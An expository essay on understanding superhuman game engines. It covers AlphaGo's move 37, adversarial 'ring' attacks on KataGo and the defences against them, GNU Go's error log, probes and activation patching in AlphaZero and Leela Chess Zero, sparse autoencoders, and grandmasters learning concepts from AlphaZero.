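In March 2016, on move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players generally avoided such moves because a stone there lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move "goes against all conventional teaching". AlphaGo won the game and the match, four games to one.

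The number people usually quote about this move is one in 10,000, which Google gives as the chance that a human would have played it. If anything, this low probability counted against the move, because AlphaGo used its predictions of human play to prioritize moves in its search.

The published search method may explain how the program chose the move anyway. AlphaGo's bonus for little-explored moves is proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the move's predicted probability and n is the number of earlier tries. After 2,999 tries, a move with P = 0.3 has the same bonus as an untried move with P = 0.0001. The search therefore tries unlikely moves occasionally, but such a move can become the most-tried one only if the positions that follow it score well.

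If the version that played Lee worked in the same way, AlphaGo chose move 37 because its evaluations of later positions outweighed the prediction. This describes the mechanism accurately, but it would fit any surprising move, including a bad one, and it leaves out what was good about those positions. Go players have since supplied their own reasons for the move. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) still calls it a "single creative play", and its creativity was apparent from the result.

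Two games later, Lee played move 78, which Google also rates at one in 10,000. AlphaGo lost that game, its only defeat of the match. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that the move seemed to be a turning point, but that it was hard to work out which weakness had caused the loss. The team had every number the program had calculated, but couldn't tell from them why it had lost.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

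By 2022, KataGo's strongest network could compete with top professionals even without search, and many of them used it to study. Wang and colleagues then trained a program solely to beat it.

Their attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started with random weights and trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker had no chance against a strong opponent, so the researchers started it on an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

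The first attacker this training produced won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use, a few stray attacker stones in KataGo's largest area could stop that area from counting. The researchers then wrote a rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining moves were inside territory it couldn't lose, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

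Repeating the training against this protected version produced a different attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

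This second attacker won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. It won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72 per cent of 50 when KataGo searched ten million. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search is hardly a practical defence. The attack used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training.

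One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is an expert Go player who learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way, so the method doesn't depend on a lucky sequence of moves.

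The attacker wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent these results because they rank all players on a single scale. The attacker's win rate implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and an amateur who beats the attacker would have to be rated higher still. But KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs.

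As with the network that sorts lists, test results support predictions only about cases from the same source. KataGo's games against itself, and against people trying to play well, rarely contained large rings under attack, but an opponent who knows the weakness can create one in nearly every game.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after more training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved network, which was searching 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

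In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two of their own. For the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker, which they then retrained to beat that version. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network detects local patterns and combines them over many layers, which might make it hard to recognise a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer can directly combine information from any parts of the board.

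The table gives results for the first two defences.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions in training, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
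| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. That recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the attacker uses the delay to revive a dead group. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason.

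The vision transformer reached professional strength and was just as vulnerable to ring attacks, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training. Playing only against opponents with the same blind spot does little to correct it.

The rings in these attacks look much alike to a person, and a novice can quickly learn how to respond. The defended networks learned to beat each attacker they had faced, but not to recognise what the attacks had in common. The latest network in Tseng and colleagues' results dates from May 2024, so the results don't cover those that KataGo's developers have trained since.

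The defences did increase the computation needed for some attacks. The newly trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5 per cent of the computation that had gone into its opponent, but it was much harder to train against an opponent that searched more. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. This measure is still a record of results, but it is more useful than a win rate against ordinary opponents. Anyone who relies on such a program can ask how hard someone has tried to break it and how much computation the attempt took. An attack that succeeds with little computation proves that the program has a weakness, but even if the known attacks need a lot, there may be an easier one that nobody has found yet.

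### Whether readable rules would have revealed the flaw

Handwritten programs made similar mistakes. GNU Go's log of errors, *closed incidents*, includes a 1999 game in which the program classified everything as alive in a capturing race, where two groups surround each other and only one can survive. KataGo makes much the same mistake when the attacker closes in on its ring of stones.

The log entry also records the cause. The code for local fights had marked three neighbouring strings of stones as capturable and impossible to save. Another part of the program therefore merged them with friendly stones outside and marked them all as safe. A developer could trace the error from one part to the next and correct it, which nobody has managed to do for KataGo's rings. But even in readable code, one mistake about capturing stones returned later in 1999 after the developers had fixed it.

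Nearly every entry in the log identifies an error by a particular move in a particular game. Developers had not caught these errors by reading the code, even though they had often written it themselves. The log doesn't show how many other errors they did catch by reading, because those would never have reached a game. But it suggests that a flaw that appears only in unusual positions could have gone unnoticed in readable rules too.

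Unlike a win rate, readable reasons can expose a fault even when the move is good. In one incident, GNU Go played a reasonable move because it wrongly calculated that it could capture a stone. In another, it proposed the right move for the right reason, but a bad suggestion overruled that proposal, and then a pattern overruled the bad suggestion by proposing the right move for the wrong reason. The developers logged both incidents as errors, although a record of results would count both moves as successes.

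KataGo's users could in principle have done something similar. Its map of predicted territory presumably showed the doomed rings as safe, and a decent amateur could have seen that they weren't. But someone would have had to look at the map in the right kind of position. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, despite three years of intensive use. A search for ways to beat the program brought such positions to light.

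The fix for early passing shows where a handwritten rule can still help. Territory that a player can't lose has an exact definition, so a short piece of code can check for it regardless of how the network evaluates the position. Whether a ring of stones is safe depends on a fight that may take dozens of moves. A rule against losing rings would have to predict how that fight ends, which is what the network gets wrong.

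### Activity in layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the flaw inside the network. They compared KataGo's activations in a position with a ring to those in the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels. Each channel is a grid with one activation per point on the board.

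The researchers then gave the ring position to a later KataGo network that had trained on such attacks. Its activations differed from the original network's in the same few channels that had changed when the ring was broken, and the differences were similar. This suggests that these channels are related to how KataGo evaluates rings, and that the extra training changed that evaluation.

The finding narrows down where to look, but it explains much less than GNU Go's log does. Any network that distinguishes a ring from a broken ring must respond differently to them somewhere, so a difference alone doesn't establish a mistake. It also doesn't identify what the channels represent, which could be the number of liberties, the presence of eyes or something that players have no word for. The extra training altered these channels, but networks trained in the same way kept losing to new rings. To go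 further, researchers would need a way to test whether a particular idea is present in a network's activations.

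## Finding known chess concepts inside neural networks

To test whether a network's activations contain an idea, researchers need many positions labelled with that idea. In Go, someone would have to write a program that counts the liberties of a ring or decides whether a group has two eyes. Chess researchers already had programs like this, because Stockfish's handwritten evaluation had scored mobility, king safety and threats for years. They could record a network's activations in thousands of positions and measure how well those activations predicted each score.

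### How a linear probe works

In this research, a concept is any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, one concept is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another is Stockfish's mobility score. A linear probe predicts the number from the activations of one layer by multiplying each activation by a weight, then adding the products and a constant together.

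Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the probe's weights were 0.5, 0 and −0.2, with a constant of 0.1. In a position where the activations are 4, 7 and 1, the probe predicts 2 + 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.9. If the actual mobility score is 1.7, the squared error is 0.04. The three weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction rises when the activations move along it.

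McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used such probes to study AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. For each concept that has a range of values, they chose the weights w and the constant b that gave the lowest value of:

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|)

Here zₙ stands for the activations in position n, cₙ for the concept's true value there, and N for the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Without it, a probe could fit coincidences in its training positions, because each layer of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations and the probe has a weight for each. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its sum into a probability before comparing it with the label.

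McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others. The score, r², is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to that of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Yes-or-no concepts get a similar score, where 50 per cent accuracy is 0 and 90 per cent is 0.8.

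A probe's high score is evidence that the network learned a concept only if a simpler probe scores lower. For example, a probe can count the pieces from the raw board alone, so finding a piece count in layer 10 does not show that the network learned to count them. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared each probe with one trained on the raw board and one trained on a network with random weights. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

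### What AlphaZero's activations contained

The researchers tested 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 (2016) and 116 that they programmed themselves. The Stockfish concepts are the total score and 12 terms, from material to space, in variants by side and stage of the game. The same 12 terms later appeared in Stockfish 12's table. Stockfish's developers have since deleted those terms, but researchers still use them to describe the networks that replaced them. The other 116 concepts are mostly narrower facts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once or how many passed pawns a player has.

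McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero for a million steps, each a small adjustment to the network's weights, and saved copies along the way. They then trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved copy. The results for each concept form a grid, which they call a what-when-where plot, that shows when in training and at which of the 20 layers the concept became readable.

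| Concept | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8 | r² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards, after 64,000 steps |
| Could the opponent give checkmate at once, if it were their turn? | Researchers | High accuracy, rising through the network |
| Can a player capture the enemy queen? | Researchers | High accuracy |
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | Lower accuracy, best in early layers of the trained network |
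| Imbalance between combinations of pieces | Stockfish 8 | Readable in early layers, but not in the last |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop | Researchers | Low accuracy even at its best |

The probes recovered almost none of these concepts from an untrained network, except simple ones such as piece counts. Many became much easier for the probes to detect at around 32,000 training steps, roughly when AlphaZero also began to favor standard opening moves. A second training run gave very similar plots. Since AlphaZero was trained without human games, this is good evidence that some human chess concepts reflect the game itself and not just the habits of human players.

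A few concepts scored close to zero throughout. Most of the poorly recovered concepts concern pawns, but the probe may be the cause. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need many weights to follow them, which the sparsity penalty discourages. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example. If a group of 64 activations, one for each square, marks any enemy queen that can be captured, the penalty might leave the probe with weights only for the squares where this happens most often. The probe would then miss queens on other squares, even though the network had marked them perfectly.

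The probes' largest errors were also informative. The researchers looked at the positions in which a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them the prediction was more favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Shannon warned that an evaluation formula has no meaning in such positions. Stockfish could score them badly without much harm because its search continued until the exchange was over. AlphaZero's search might stop in the middle, so its network needed some estimate of what would happen next. The apparent failure to recover Stockfish's concept may therefore have been a sign that the network was computing something more useful.

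### Describing the network's score in human terms

McGrath and colleagues also reversed the calculation. Instead of predicting concepts from activations, they predicted AlphaZero's own score for a position from the concepts:

predicted score = tanh(w·c + b)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of the network's score. When the list c contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights took about 128,000 steps to settle near the values players usually give these pieces.

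The researchers then used six of Stockfish's terms instead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version of the study, repeats this analysis with three training runs. Material and space were the first terms with detectable weights, after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became detectable after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from about 32,000. The weight for imbalance ended close to zero, which fits the probes' failure to detect imbalance in the last layer.

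Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, watched games between saved copies of the network and reached a similar account of the order in which it learned. The copy from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the copy from 16,000, which he thought evaluated material only crudely. He thought the copy from 64,000 steps improved mainly in evaluating king safety.

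These weights summarise how the score varies with the concepts, just as Wu and colleagues' decision trees summarised a network's medical predictions. They don't show that the network calculates mobility and multiplies it by a weight. The shared concepts also don't account for all of AlphaZero's preferences. In one well-known Ruy Lopez position, Black can develop a knight to f6 or push a pawn to a6, and many players consider the moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights. Two gave the knight move a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move almost as much. A user of any one network would see a strong preference and might look for a chess reason that does not exist.

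### Information that is present and information that is used

The main objection to probes is that a concept can be readable from a network that doesn't use it. Every chess concept is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information. The network can only rearrange it, and a probe tests whether a layer holds it in a form that a weighted sum can extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to encrypting a photograph, which preserves its information but makes it much harder to understand.

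A concept that can be read from a network might still have no effect on the choice of move, as with KataGo's map of predicted territory. A probe might also be responding to something that usually accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues state that their method finds correlations and cannot establish causes.

One way to test for causes is to alter a single concept in the position, but this is often impossible in chess. If a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so at least two concepts change together. The alternative is to keep the position and change the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues worried that this could put the network into a state that never occurs in real play, where its output might mean little.

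### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A later experiment changed activations in a way that reduces this problem. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network considers future moves when its search is switched off. Without search, Leela still plays better than most amateurs. It could do so with shortcuts based on the current position, such as favouring any knight move that attacks two pieces. It might also work out what will happen after the move.

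The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 components called attention heads pass information between squares. Each head calculates a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that set how much information each square receives from each of the others.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, because those were less likely to be solvable by a shortcut. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's future square, h4, should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

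To test this, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that made the winning move bad but hardly affected the smaller network's choice.
2. They ran Leela on both positions and recorded its activations.
3. They ran it again on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
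4. They measured how far the probability of the winning move fell.

The replacement activations come from a position the network processed normally, so they are more realistic than arbitrary numbers. A large fall means that the original activations held information the network's output depended on.

Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the move. Replacing the layer 10 activations at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the destination of the first move, and the square they had altered. Replacing the activations there lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

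They also found a likely route for the information, an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the destination of the second move to the destination of the first. They set the one number that controls this connection to zero and left about 1.5 million others like it in the network unchanged. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

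Other heads pass information along the lines on which a particular piece moves. In puzzles that continued past the player's second move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from that move's destination square in the heads for the piece being moved. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe showed that the activations encode the future move. Given the destination of the first move, it predicted the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

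Together these experiments are much stronger evidence of use than a probe alone. But the researchers ran them on puzzles selected because look-ahead was likely. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also didn't work out Leela's complete procedure or test whether it compares different lines of play.

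In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines of play. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how it does so depends heavily on the position, so an account of how it solves one puzzle may be a poor guide to how it solves another.

### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

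Even information that affects the output may not decide it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network and found many "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network's final choice was different.

To read a middle layer, they passed its activations directly to the part of the network that assigns probabilities to moves, skipping all later layers. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the move the network would choose if it ended at that layer. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

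To check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them. The destination of the player's second move was again unusually important. A probe could identify that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The network also outputs an estimate of who will win, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was more favourable to the player after the winning move than after the move the network ranked highest.

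The forgotten solutions have something in common. About 87 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, which is usually sensible. They used Stockfish 8's handwritten terms to measure this. For each layer, they calculated:

preference for a concept = Σ p(m) × (value after move m − value before it)

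The sum runs over all legal moves, and p(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m. In an invented example, a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, its preference for king safety is −12 + 7 = −5. If a later layer assigns them 0.1 and 0.9, its preference is −4 + 9 = +5. In Leela, the later layers did shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

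The researchers then altered the activations to weaken these preferences. The most effective change, made just before the final layer, reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Changes in random directions helped much less.

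This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the effect must come from making the network favor riskier moves in general. This helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the network implements the preference.

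The final layers make the network far stronger overall, so they are not simply a defect. In a tournament between layers, the complete network had an Elo rating of 2,268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier had 1,670. The goal of training does not explain the failures. Leela's network learns to imitate the choices of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its tries went to the winning move.

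Someone who inspected only Leela's middle layers could truthfully report that the network had represented a checkmate and that this had raised the probability of the right move. But that report would be wrong as an explanation of the move Leela finally chose. A faithful explanation has to cover both look-ahead and the calculations that compete with it.

### Concepts when the starting position changes

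Probes can also mislead when researchers train and test them on similar positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this with Chess960, a form of chess that randomises the starting order of the back-row pieces. Players can't rely on memorised openings, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

Researchers studied a network with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at about 2,750 Elo without search, but plays Chess960 only at close to amateur level. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The table gives the results for sparse probes trained only on standard chess.

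| Concept | Accuracy in standard chess | Accuracy in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83% | 77% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 85% | 76% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 84% | 72% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% |

With two other kinds of probe included, accuracy falls by about 1 to 12 percentage points, less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than on understanding the concepts. The network's poor play in Chess960 fits that view, but the probes don't establish it, because a probe trained on standard chess may itself have learned patterns that accompany a concept only in standard positions. Training the probes on Chess960 instead gave even lower accuracy for several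 concepts, but 40 positions per concept are very few for training. The study also doesn't compare its results with those of probes on the raw board or on an untrained network.

Accuracy was usually highest in the early layers, at around 70 to 85 per cent, and fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". McGrath and colleagues had seen similar declines in AlphaZero for threats and imbalance, but suggested that the network might simply use a concept in an early layer and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who looks only at the last layer could therefore miss a concept that contributed to the decision.

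### Looking for concepts without labels

Probes find only the concepts that someone has thought to label. McGrath and colleagues also tried to break AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without labels. They could interpret some of these, such as a pattern in layer 3 that seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. Researchers have since looked for concepts that chess players did not already have, for example in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

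Sparse autoencoders are another method of this kind. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a list of activations x from a few items in a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each feature dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is its strength in the current position, and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation while penalising large strengths, so that most strengths are zero in any one position. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one understandable property.

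Checking whether the features are the right ones is usually hard, but board games make it easier because a program can calculate the true properties of the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested the method on two language models, one trained on records of chess games and the other on records of Othello, a simpler board game. These models only predict the next move and never receive the board as input, so they have to infer where the pieces are from the list of moves.

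For chess, the researchers checked 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They used two measures, both from 0 to 1. Coverage is how well the best single feature for each property matches it, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction is how much of the board someone can recover by combining all the features that are reliable when active.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
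|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction because several features may each detect only some cases of the same property. Karvonen and colleagues score each match with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of a feature's signals that are correct, and R is the share of true cases it detects. If a feature for "knight on f3" is right 95 per cent of the time it signals but detects only a third of such knights, its F1 is 0.49. Two other features might detect the rest, so someone could still recover the board from all three, even though no single feature would mean "knight on f3".

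The linear probes recovered nearly all of this information from the activations, but the autoencoders missed some of it. So if an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, an auditor can't conclude that the network lacks that concept. These properties are also only the locations of pieces, which are far simpler than a judgement about whether an attack will succeed.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies a variant of the method to Leela, comparing activations after good and bad continuations of the same position to look for features related to Leela's plans. Poupart presents a few hand-picked features that seem to concern piece safety and rook threats. But a simple classifier that used the features to tell good continuations from bad ones had an F1 of only 0.54 to 0.58. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds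 were equally common, so the features captured little of what made one plan better than another.

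## Teaching people the ideas behind an engine's moves

Researchers still can't name most of the patterns inside chess networks, but players may be able to learn from those networks anyway. A lesson is useful if people play better after it, even if it teaches an idea the engine never used and so doesn't faithfully explain the engine's moves.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Professional Go players improved after they began to study with superhuman programs, even though the programs gave them moves, win rates and long variations but no list of reasons like the one GNU Go had printed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program to compare the win rate after each move with the win rates after moves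 the program would have chosen, generating 58 billion game patterns that never occurred. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and became associated with better decisions.

The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. According to a summary of earlier research in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of the new kind came out. Quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. The summary also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new program, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life may have left the soldiers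 less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is better evidence than the timing alone.

Better moves aren't evidence that players understand the ideas behind them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes replaying 300 years of recorded games with an algorithm similar to AlphaGo's successor. The algorithm chose the same moves as people more often in later games, with a steep rise from 2017. A player who memorises the opening a program plays most often will match it more often and make better moves without knowing why they are good. Even a move that is new to human play may be a copy, because the first person to borrow it from a program will appear to have invented it.

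### Searching for concepts that have no names

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to teach more specific ideas by looking inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. The researchers had no labels to guide them and started from the program's search. In each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. If the selected line follows a plan, some concept should be more strongly present in the network's activations along that line than along the others.

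Schut and colleagues represent the concept as a direction v, with one weight for each of the d activations in a layer. They find it by solving:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for every t and j

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) for those at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. The inequality is reversed if the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and a computer can solve the problem reliably.

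Minimising the sum pushes most weights to zero, as the penalty in a sparse probe does. Taken literally, the constraints allow all the weights to be zero, so a working version has to require some minimum difference between the lines. Suppose that minimum is 1 and a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (5, 2, 3) in the preferred line and (3, 3, 3) in a rejected one, and after two moves they are (4, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 2.5). The differences are (2, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −0.5). The smallest v that satisfies both conditions is (1, 0, 0), so the concept is the first activation.

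In a real layer with 16,384 activations, some direction will separate almost any pair of lines, and it may mean nothing outside the position it came from. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network:

1. They searched for other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the latest copy from AlphaZero's training that chose the finished network's move in less than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
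3. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They measured how often the two networks chose the same move in the remaining prototypes.

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who learned from prototypes improved faster on the concept. In 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes apparently taught them more than the one concept. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

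The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations in positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which each set varied. They then calculated:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from k human directions − error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty is 0.08. A concept's novelty had to be above zero for every k tested, and 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test failed this one. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty score compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. It can't show that grandmasters don't know an idea, because they may know it but rarely reach positions where it applies.

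### A queen move to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, which stands on f8 with weakened defences. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and try to break through. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the grandmaster who faced the position also chose this capture. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but the researchers describe it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

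They summarise the concept as roughly dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, and warn that any label would oversimplify it. A player who knew only this summary wouldn't know when to switch sides and when to continue the attack. Players have to learn that by studying several prototypes.

The reason for the move is easier to state in a prototype of another concept. One grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, waits for Black to attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3, reaching the grandmaster's position but with Black's pawn on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points of material for 6. White stands better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved. Readers can check this explanation by comparing the two versions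 of the position in an engine.

In a second prototype of that concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They measured how the new concept related to known ones and found links with recapturing pieces and with Stockfish's old term for space, which give some idea of the concept but don't define it.

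### Four grandmasters before and after

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles built from three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

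| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

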